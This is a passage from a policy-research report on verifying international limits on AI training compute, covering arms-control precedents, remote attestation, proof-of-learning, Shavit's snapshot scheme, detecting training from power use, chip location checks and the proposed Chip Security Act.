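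The United States still had some knowledge of Russia's nuclear forces after inspections stopped. In January 2025 the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by stopping inspections, but not of exceeding the limits, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In the same article, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said that American intelligence could detect violations on its own.

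Both views are reasonable, because they concern violations of different sizes. Missile forces change slowly, and the Americans had nine years of inspections to build on. Without inspectors on site, they could expect to notice a large expansion but not a few extra warheads on existing missiles. If a verifier lost access to a data centre, its knowledge would become useless sooner, because operators can change what the chips are running within minutes.

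New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States had not replied by the time the treaty lapsed (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump then called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one (DW). Less than a week later, Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026).

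That informal restraint has not led to negotiations. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The United States would also find a new treaty harder to carry out than the last one. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has cut funding at several of the offices that would implement it.

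### A ban with no verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons. It does not require declarations or provide for routine inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In 1972, those members included the Soviet Union.

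The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, officially a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it.

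People revealed far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than sensors did. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts toured four of its sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts continued to deny everything. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

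The visits were inconclusive partly because the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, and AI chips present a similar problem. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose secrets from companies and its own defence research. AI companies and armed forces could make the same case against inspectors in data centres.

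### Where each failure would recur

These treaties failed in four distinct ways, which would affect a closed site and an orbital data centre differently.

| Failure | Past cases | At a closed site | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right of access | Biological Weapons Convention | Always | Always after launch, whatever the treaty says |
| Access limited to declared sites | Iraq before 1991 | If the host opens other sites but exempts this one | Less likely, because a large launch is hard to hide |
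| Access withdrawn | North Korea in 2002, Iran, New START | If the host once admitted inspectors | At every launch, on a date known in advance |
| Violation detected without effective response | 9M729, North Korea in 1993, Iran | Possible | Possible |

If a host never admits inspectors, a verifier is in the same position as Western governments were with Biopreparat, when they had suspicions and, eventually, a defector. An agreement that opened commercial data centres but exempted military ones would be closer to Tuwaitha, where inspectors' good results in one building gave no assurance about the next.

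Losing access to a satellite at launch is less damaging than the IAEA's loss of access in Iran. The verifier knows in advance when its last inspection will be and can prepare for it. The host's technicians lose access at the same moment, so nobody can swap the chips afterwards without sending up another spacecraft. Orbit therefore preserves continuity of knowledge about the hardware better than a sealed room does, but not about the software, which the operator can still change by radio.

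Notice before launch would therefore matter a great deal. The IAEA once required states to submit a plant's design only 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. It now asks for the design as soon as a state decides to build. Iran stopped following this rule in 2021. A similar rule for satellites would have to give inspectors time to examine the chips before launch.

Better access for inspectors would not have made governments respond effectively to known breaches. The United States knew about Russia's 9M729 missile, and the IAEA's board has twice declared Iran in breach. North Korea took 13 years to get from the first discrepancy to a bomb, so other governments had plenty of time to act, but they did not stop it. They might have only days to respond to a breach of a limit on AI training.

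### Are chips like uranium?

Writers on AI verification often take nuclear safeguards as their model. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention and international export controls. They propose a global register that records who has held each chip, much like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material.

The comparison between enriched uranium and advanced chips works best for supply. States need specialised equipment to make either one, and outsiders can try to control who gets it. Chips may be easier to control this way. Iraq enriched uranium partly with a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later published. A state could also make chips with old equipment, but it would need many more chips to do the same work.

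Chips are also easier to account for. They are separate objects, so inspectors can count them without a measurement error like the 80 kg of plutonium. Hidden chips lose value as newer ones appear, whereas Iran's missing uranium stockpile will be as dangerous in 2046 as it is now, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

The comparison between nuclear material and chips fails because a state can train a forbidden model without moving its chips. To make a bomb, a state has to take nuclear material out of the place where inspectors expect to find it, and accounts, seals and cameras are designed to detect its removal. With chips, an inspector could confirm that every seal was intact and every chip was in its rack even on the day an illegal training run finished.

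The centrifuge is a better nuclear counterpart to the chip. Centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and counting them does not show which they are making. The IAEA therefore samples the uranium, because its enrichment level shows what the machines have done. Inspectors could also examine an AI model, but an operator can copy it or send it elsewhere in minutes, and need not show them every model it has trained. A verifier who counted chips would thus learn roughly as much as the IAEA would from counting Iran's centrifuges without ever sampling their output.

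The politics of a limit on AI training would also differ from those of the NPT, which requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are exempt, although all five have volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection. A limit on AI training would have to bind the United States and China above all, because they lead the field. The closer political precedents are therefore the INF Treaty and New START, in which rivals of similar strength inspected each other. Under both treaties, inspectors could not return without the host government's consent.

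## Remote attestation and proofs about training runs

Inspectors who cannot reach the chips might still get some evidence from them through remote attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. Companies already sell this feature for a different purpose, to customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre and want to hide their models and data from the owner. These customers can run their work in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Attestation lets them confirm that the protection is on before they send anything secret. Nvidia calls the combination Confidential Computing.

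### How attestation works, and whom it relies on

A chip that supports attestation holds a secret number, its private key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes the private key in the chip. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a key fused into the silicon that no software on the machine can read. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy, and the design to keep the key from the chip's owner.
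2. As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short string worked out from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. The verifier has to trust the very first piece, because nothing checks it.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The reply must contain this number, which shows that the report is new. Here the verifier relies on nobody else, although the operator controls the network and can simply fail to pass the message on.
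4. The chip signs a report containing the challenge and the hashes. In Nvidia's system, a report from the machine's central processor accompanies it, so the verifier also has to trust the maker of that processor, Intel or AMD.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of expected values. Nvidia publishes the list and runs an online service that makes the comparison. It also supplies software with which customers can make the comparison themselves, but the expected values still come from Nvidia.

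Almost every step depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer. A business customer can usually accept this, since Nvidia has little to gain by helping a data centre steal from its tenants. Rival states would find it harder. China and the United States, for example, would each have to trust the other's companies about the chips they make. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers the possibility that a chipmaker and a chip owner might work together against the verifier. Chipmakers could partly address these concerns by using published security designs, such as Google's OpenTitan, which every party can examine. The parties would still need to check that the finished chip matched the published design, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

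### What a valid report leaves open

According to Nvidia's documentation, attestation proves that a chip is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware" (the built-in software that controls the chip). A limit on training compute applies to the total FLOP used to train a model, across every chip that worked on it. Every chip in a data centre could pass attestation, and a verifier still wouldn't know that total.

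The same firmware runs every kind of work, so a chip training a forbidden model and a chip answering users' questions can both return a valid attestation report. The report can also cover the operator's own program, if trusted software hashes the program before running it. But a hash identifies a program only to someone who already has a copy, so somebody would still have to read the code and work out what it does. Baker and colleagues consider this an open problem, because even when the verifier can check the system software, it is hard to establish what code ran and where the model and data were if the operator has tried to obscure them. The trusted execution environment does not help, because it was designed to conceal the work from outsiders, including the verifier.

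Another difficulty is that Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up, while the run in the worked example lasts 29 days. Repeating the challenge every hour would show that the same software was loaded each time, but not how many operations the chip had performed in between. To count them, the chip would need a trustworthy meter or log, and attestation could then confirm that the meter was the right one.

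Attestation can make a register of chips more reliable, but it cannot show that the register is complete, because it provides no information about chips that never report. Suppose 10,000 chips at a site return valid reports, but the operator has never connected another 1,000 chips there to the verifier. The 10,000 reports would look the same without the other 1,000, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. If a registered chip stops reporting, the verifier knows that something has changed, but not whether the chip is broken, switched off, in a warehouse or training a model. Older chips may be unable to report at all. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade them or even find them.

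### From one chip to a rack

A common objection in papers on AI verification is that confidential computing protects only one chip at a time, which would make it nearly useless for training runs that need thousands. This was largely correct until recently. As of its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia allowed only one Blackwell chip in each protected virtual machine. Eight chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, could work together in a protected mode, but the data passing between them was not encrypted.

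Nvidia has since removed this limit for small groups. Up to eight Blackwell-generation B200 or B300 chips can now work together over encrypted links, and the *Release Notes* for Nvidia's cloud software list the B200 for use in groups. Nvidia says that confidential computing extends across the whole 72-chip Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which is now in production. It also says that the companies adopting confidential computing include Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI.

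The 10,000 chips in the worked example would fill 1,250 groups of eight, or about 139 racks. To attest a training run on all of them, the verifier would need to know that the racks formed one system and that every report came from the right part of it. Two Nvidia engineers told an industry conference in June that the company had a solution for several machines working together (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They also listed problems the industry had yet to solve, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards, and the difficulty of binding separate components into one trusted system. The old objection therefore no longer holds for a rack, but it may still hold for a whole cluster.

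Attestation of a rack might be more useful for a cap on cluster speed than for a limit on total compute, because an attested list of connected chips is direct evidence of their combined speed. The list would not show that the rack had no other connections.

The slowdown from confidential computing is unlikely to prevent its adoption. When Nvidia tested a 397-billion-parameter language model answering requests on B300 chips, confidential computing reduced each chip's output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. Training sends far more data between chips, so the slowdown could be different.

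### Possession of the hardware

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated such protections, and the host of a closed site has that access at all times, unobserved. Shavit accepts that attestation may deter most operators but not a well-resourced state with unlimited access to its own chips.

Nobody can open a satellite in orbit, so its chips are protected from physical tampering once it launches. Before launch, however, the owner or its contractors buy the chips, assemble the satellite and load the software, and they may have the hardware to themselves for months. If they tamper with a chip during that time, nobody can examine it for evidence after launch.

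An attestation from orbit is only as reliable as the verifier's knowledge of the hardware at launch. If inspectors had followed the chips from the factory to the rocket, the later reports could be more credible than any from a closed site. Without such an inspection, being in orbit protects the owner's secrets from thieves but does almost nothing to stop the owner from deceiving the verifier. If someone discovered a flaw in that generation of chips a year after launch, the owner might be able to correct the software by radio, but the verifier could not retrieve the chip to check whether anyone had already exploited the flaw.

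### Proof-of-learning

Another approach is to check the training run instead of the chip. It comes from a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues, who wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a model. Their method, proof-of-learning, uses the same kind of replay as the on-site checks described earlier.

As Shavit describes it, the developer saves a copy of the model after every k steps. The verifier starts from one copy, W(i), repeats the next k steps, and obtains its own version of the next copy, W′(i+k). It accepts the segment if the two versions are close enough:

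distance between W(i+k) and W′(i+k) < ε

The verifier needs the tolerance ε because small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic make even two honest repetitions diverge. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, checking 1% of the segments would take 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could do in about three days at the rate in the worked example.

Proof-of-learning has no formal security guarantee, and later papers showed that a false training record could pass the original test. Like any method that replays training, it covers only the runs the developer declares.

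### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's 2023 paper tried to close that gap by tying the records to the chips. The scheme was only an outline, and Shavit presented several parts of it as unsolved problems, but much of the later work on verification starts from it. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses a chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage. It keeps a hash of this snapshot where the operator cannot alter it.
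2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the settings, the data and regular copies of the model. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, which reveal nothing but prevent later changes.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the operator's chips. They confirm each serial number, collect the hashes of the snapshots and look for signs of tampering.
4. For every snapshot, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to it. The two sides replay segments of the transcript on a machine that both trust, and software there works out whether the run broke the rules.

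The snapshot is useful because it depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. A piece of a model contains millions of numbers, so nobody could match one by chance. To ensure that a transcript covers a model's whole history, Shavit would require every run to begin from random numbers that the verifier can confirm. The operator might also have to commit to the data and settings before training started.

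The number of chips that inspectors would have to examine depends on how likely a single chip is to hold an incriminating snapshot. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula simplifies to:

- q = (n ÷ C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))
- chips to inspect per year = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

Here n is the number of chips the run needs, C is the number the operator owns, f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day, and m is the number of days in which the verifier wants to find the violation. The first line gives q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds the evidence, and p is the verifier's target chance of catching the run. Shavit uses one snapshot every ten days, a 30-day period and a 90% chance of detection. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year if they worked at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, then q is about 0.3%, and inspectors would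 need to examine 771 chips a year.

Shavit's figures for other runs are below. The last three rows are projections of future training runs.

| Training run | FLOP | Operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1×10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6×10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
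| 1 trillion parameters | 1.3×10²⁶ | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 1.3×10²⁸ | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

Cutting the threshold to a tenth, or having ten times as many chips, requires roughly ten times as many inspections. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

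A snapshot taken before the model passes the threshold doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped in time. Shavit's figures therefore apply only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. To catch smaller violations, or to catch one before it was complete, a verifier would have to aim to detect runs at a fraction of the legal limit and inspect more chips.

At the site in the worked example, the sampling itself would be easy. If all 10,000 chips continued for another 29 days after passing 10²⁵ FLOP, about 94% of them would hold an incriminating snapshot, and examining two chips would give the verifier a more than 99% chance of finding one. The verifier would need to examine many chips only if a run used a small share of a large stock.

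### Where the scheme needs access

Shavit would have preferred chips to report their hashes remotely, but the scheme includes physical inspection because the operator might have tampered with the firmware that takes the snapshots. Most attacks on hardware leave damage that is hard to hide, so an inspector who examines the chip later has a good chance of noticing. Because the operator cannot know which chips the inspector will choose, it would have to leave every chip used in the run untouched to be sure of avoiding detection.

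Inspectors do not need to enter the building for this, because technicians can remove the servers that hold the AI chips. The operator could take out the storage and send the selected servers to a neutral place. A host that refuses to admit foreigners to a military data centre might accept this arrangement, which is probably the most promising part of the scheme for a closed site. It still counts as physical access, because the verifier's staff handle the chips, and it would fail if the host refused to hand them over.

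Neither arrangement is possible in orbit. The hashes are tiny, and even a whole model could reach the ground in minutes, but nobody could examine the chip that had produced the hashes. The verifier would therefore have to depend on remote attestation alone, which Shavit thought insufficient against a capable state.

Even with better access, the scheme would need a complete register of chips and a method of checking transcripts that a state cannot defeat. Shavit calls a method "J-efficient" if the check takes at most J units of time, and "F-hard" if producing a false transcript that is likely to pass takes at least F. Proof-of-learning assumed a forger who wanted to avoid the expense of training. A state might willingly spend twice as much to hide a violation, and it would also have the true transcript to work from, so F would have to be very large. Shavit knew of no method that met this standard.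 One suggestion was that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

The firmware also could not reliably detect when a snapshot was needed, because the same chips run climate models and other scientific software. Shavit expected that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found a way to recognise large-scale training. Until then, the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator had agreed to have monitored.

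### Progress on proving a run

Researchers have since made replay more systematic and reduced the computation it requires, mostly for customers who pay another company to train a model. In *OVIG* (2026), the customer publishes the initial model, the data and the training procedure. The provider trains the model, keeps the intermediate states and commits to the full record. A random draw then decides which parts a committee will repeat, and the provider gets paid if every one of them passes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) adds a sealed record of measurements from each training step. It groups the steps by these measurements and draws a random sample from each group, so that unusual steps are less likely to be missed.

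Unlike a customer of this kind, a treaty verifier has no order to check the training run against and may have no penalty comparable to withholding payment. More importantly, a state that trained a forbidden model would probably not submit a record of it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a shared machine. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an operator could prove that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without showing anyone its data or code. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder for training than for running a finished model because training takes a long time and often involves randomness, each step depends on the last, and the whole computation is orders of magnitude larger.

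Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove properties of the finished model, using test inputs that the auditor selects after the developer has committed to the model. For the operations they covered, producing a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps, which makes the method practical but also means that a verifier cannot use the proof to determine how much compute the developer used. The method would suit a rule about model capabilities better than a limit on training.

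*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that trusted execution environments alone cannot establish which data a developer used or whether training followed the agreed procedure, and recommends combining them with records of the data's origin and cryptographic proofs. However, in April 2026 Ansari placed proof-of-training among the least mature of twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, and also among those a treaty would need most.

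Showing that a data centre ran nothing undeclared is harder, and work on it is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that the verifier could later check it against the declared work. Both sides would have to trust the device. Because it sits at the data centre, the host could not easily give the verifier a reason to trust it without letting someone in.

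### Recognising training from its power use

Workload classification uses a program trained to identify, from measurements such as power use, whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. It addresses the problem that led Shavit to exempt some chips. Ansari reported an accuracy of 95% across ten types of model, in clouds where users had no reason to disguise their work. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against operators who did disguise their work, but researchers published four such tests within the next eight months.

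Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine types of chip. They also invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, alternately improving the disguises and the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 1,610 five-second recordings.

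Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. During training, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in unison, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used one H200 to test the method Scher and Thiergart had described, which compares later readings with a recording of permitted work. The detector needs no examples of training, disguised or otherwise.

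| Study | Undisguised training | Disguised training | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases | Chips whose readings the operator cannot falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra test | A sensor at the chip, probably with continuous monitoring on site |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | At least 96% of five-minute periods | At least 87% of runs over a day | A secure meter on the power supply |
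| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | At least 99.9% | A sensor at the chip and an honest recording of permitted work |

These are good results for a first year of work, and they show that hiding a training run takes extra time or compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%, which would stretch the 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days. The only disguise that evaded the facility meter for long needed 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model, at least in small experiments. A verifier would gain weeks to notice the violation and respond.

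The evidence is still narrow. Two of the studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The facility study used simulated data, and its method detects a rhythm in the power supply, so other workloads with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. None of the researchers could test every way a state might disguise training.

False alarms also become a problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training, so one check of 10,000 chips that were not training would produce about 300 false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, unless the verifier combined readings from many chips before deciding which to investigate.

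Three of the four methods need equipment at the site. Kimpson's also needs temporary access to record the permitted work, and if that recording is wrong, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Rahman and Tajdari's method doesn't need added equipment at the site, because the chips take the readings themselves and could send them from a closed site or a satellite. But the operator's software normally handles those readings, so the verifier would need hardware that prevents anyone from changing them, and would again be trusting a chip in the operator's possession.

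Classification would help most at a site whose operator has declared that no training will happen there, because any confirmed detection of training would be a violation. Where an agreement allows training up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would expect to detect training every day and would still have to find out how much compute went into each model.

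## Controls built into chips: location, metering and licences

Attestation can identify a chip and the software it has loaded, but verifying a training limit also requires knowing where the chips are and how much computing they have done. Researchers have therefore proposed adding further functions, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, to AI chips and their firmware. Some would report a chip's location or count its operations. Others would restrict its use, for example by slowing the chip down when a licence expires. Most exist only as designs, but Nvidia already runs location checks, and the US Congress may soon require them in some form for exported chips.

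### Location from signal delay

To check where a chip is, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond and no signal travels faster. Since the signal has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = 150 km × round trip in milliseconds

A chip that answers in 10 ms is therefore within 1,500 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because signals travel more slowly in cables than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. *D-GATE* (2023) describes a prototype that measured delays from a data centre in Paris. The last column applies the formula to its results:

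| Other end | Actual distance | Round trip | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring data centre | very short | 0.668 ms | 100 km |
| Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 2,775 km |
| Northern Virginia | 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 11,490 km |

The method works best with a server near the chip, or with several servers whose circles overlap. Even then, it can identify the region a chip is in but not the building.

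The main strength of locating a chip by timing its replies is that its owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a distant chip should not be able to pass as a nearby one. Satellite navigation signals, by contrast, are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But timing only locates the chip if the chip itself sends the reply. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who has a chip might extract its signing key. They propose recognising each chip by the quirks of its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

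The landmark servers used to verify chips' locations cost little compared with the chips themselves. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Transformer reports a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100–500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version of location verification has already worked on H100s.

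The most thorough assessment comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which was studying smuggling, not treaties. Its researchers compared five kinds of check: inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and electronic methods of locating chips. One of the researchers told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only in-person inspections and locating chips by timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) nevertheless concludes that timed signals have "significant shortcomings" and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads they produce.

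Location checks can give a useful lead to a customs investigator, who mainly needs to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. They are less useful to the verifier of a closed site, who already knows the address. Regular replies from 10,000 registered chips would show that they had not gone abroad, which would help to keep a register accurate. The replies would not show whether the chips had moved to another building in the same city, or what work they were doing. If some chips stopped answering, the next step would be a visit, which the host does not allow.

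### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that let customers follow the performance of their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026 the company made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia says it aims to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

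The system covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delay with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Fleet Intelligence shows that location checks can work at scale among customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia. A state that already had its chips and expected no more would have less reason to cooperate. China would also be unlikely to accept the arrangement as a treaty mechanism, because an American company collects the evidence and an American agency audits it. CSET sees a conflict of interest even when the checks are used only for export control, and recommends that a certified third party run the servers.

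### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would extend such checks to exported AI chips in general. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. It applies to high-performance chips that already fall under export controls, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, with later deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two:

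| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | within 1 year | within 2 years |
| Commerce Department requires the stronger mechanisms | compulsory if it finds them appropriate | optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

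If the bill became law in December 2026 on the committee's terms, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The "mechanism" need not be inside the chip, because the Commerce Department could accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as timed signals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents audits as the solution for data centres with no outside connection, which probably include many military ones. At a closed military site, a treaty verifier would have no signals to time and no audits to read. Rehman adds that periodic audits may be predictable, which would give an owner time to move chips before an audit.

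Another clause would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the department should be required to keep this record, because a future treaty could draw on it. The record would cover only chips exported under American rules, not those that Chinese companies make for use in China.

The Chip Security Act would become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks reproduced a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that senators would add the Act to the Senate version along with two other bills, one banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and one pushing allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,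 endorsed the three bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the bills needed before joining the package. Congressional leaders had not published the final text by 4 December, so the terms may still change.

### Industry's objections

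The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Nvidia imposed location checks on its own customers, which makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

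The dispute about timing is similar. Critics of the original 180-day deadline said that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie, a hardware-security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, replied that the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's chips, so new firmware would be enough. This is true of timed signals, but most of the counters and licences discussed below need new hardware.

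Nvidia argues on security grounds that its chips should have no backdoors and no "kill switches", meaning functions that let an outsider disable them. Criminals as well as governments could use a hidden way into a chip. Campaigners at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a "geofencing" function, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Checking a chip's location by timing its reply requires neither function and does not touch the customer's data.

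That answers the technical objection better than the commercial one. Foreign buyers may distrust any chip that reports to Washington, regardless of what it reports, and some might turn to Huawei, although its chips are still well behind. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET argues that tracking would help enforcement at an acceptable cost, but that its limitations have received too little attention.

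### Counting operations

A meter on each chip would come much closer to what a compute threshold requires. In the worked example, each of the 10,000 chips performs 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, for a total of 10²⁵. If readings from trustworthy meters at the site totalled less than 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, the verifier could rule out a run above the limit that took place entirely at that site within that year, without learning anything about the work. A run could have exceeded the limit only if it had begun earlier or continued elsewhere.

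Most sites would be busier. A site of this size could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP every month on permitted work alone, so the meter would also have to show which model each operation belonged to.

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the H100's existing counters, which record operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined owner. It might suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

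Petrie's design would scatter small security blocks across the chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and control some piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work. The cost in space is small:

- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors on an H100 = 0.5%

An owner would have to defeat many blocks, but each would be exposed, with no shared barrier around them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once engineers added the defences that payment card makers have found necessary.

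The third design, the flexHEG, puts the meter in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. Ansari recommends it for international use. No working prototype of this kind of meter exists.

### Licences that expire

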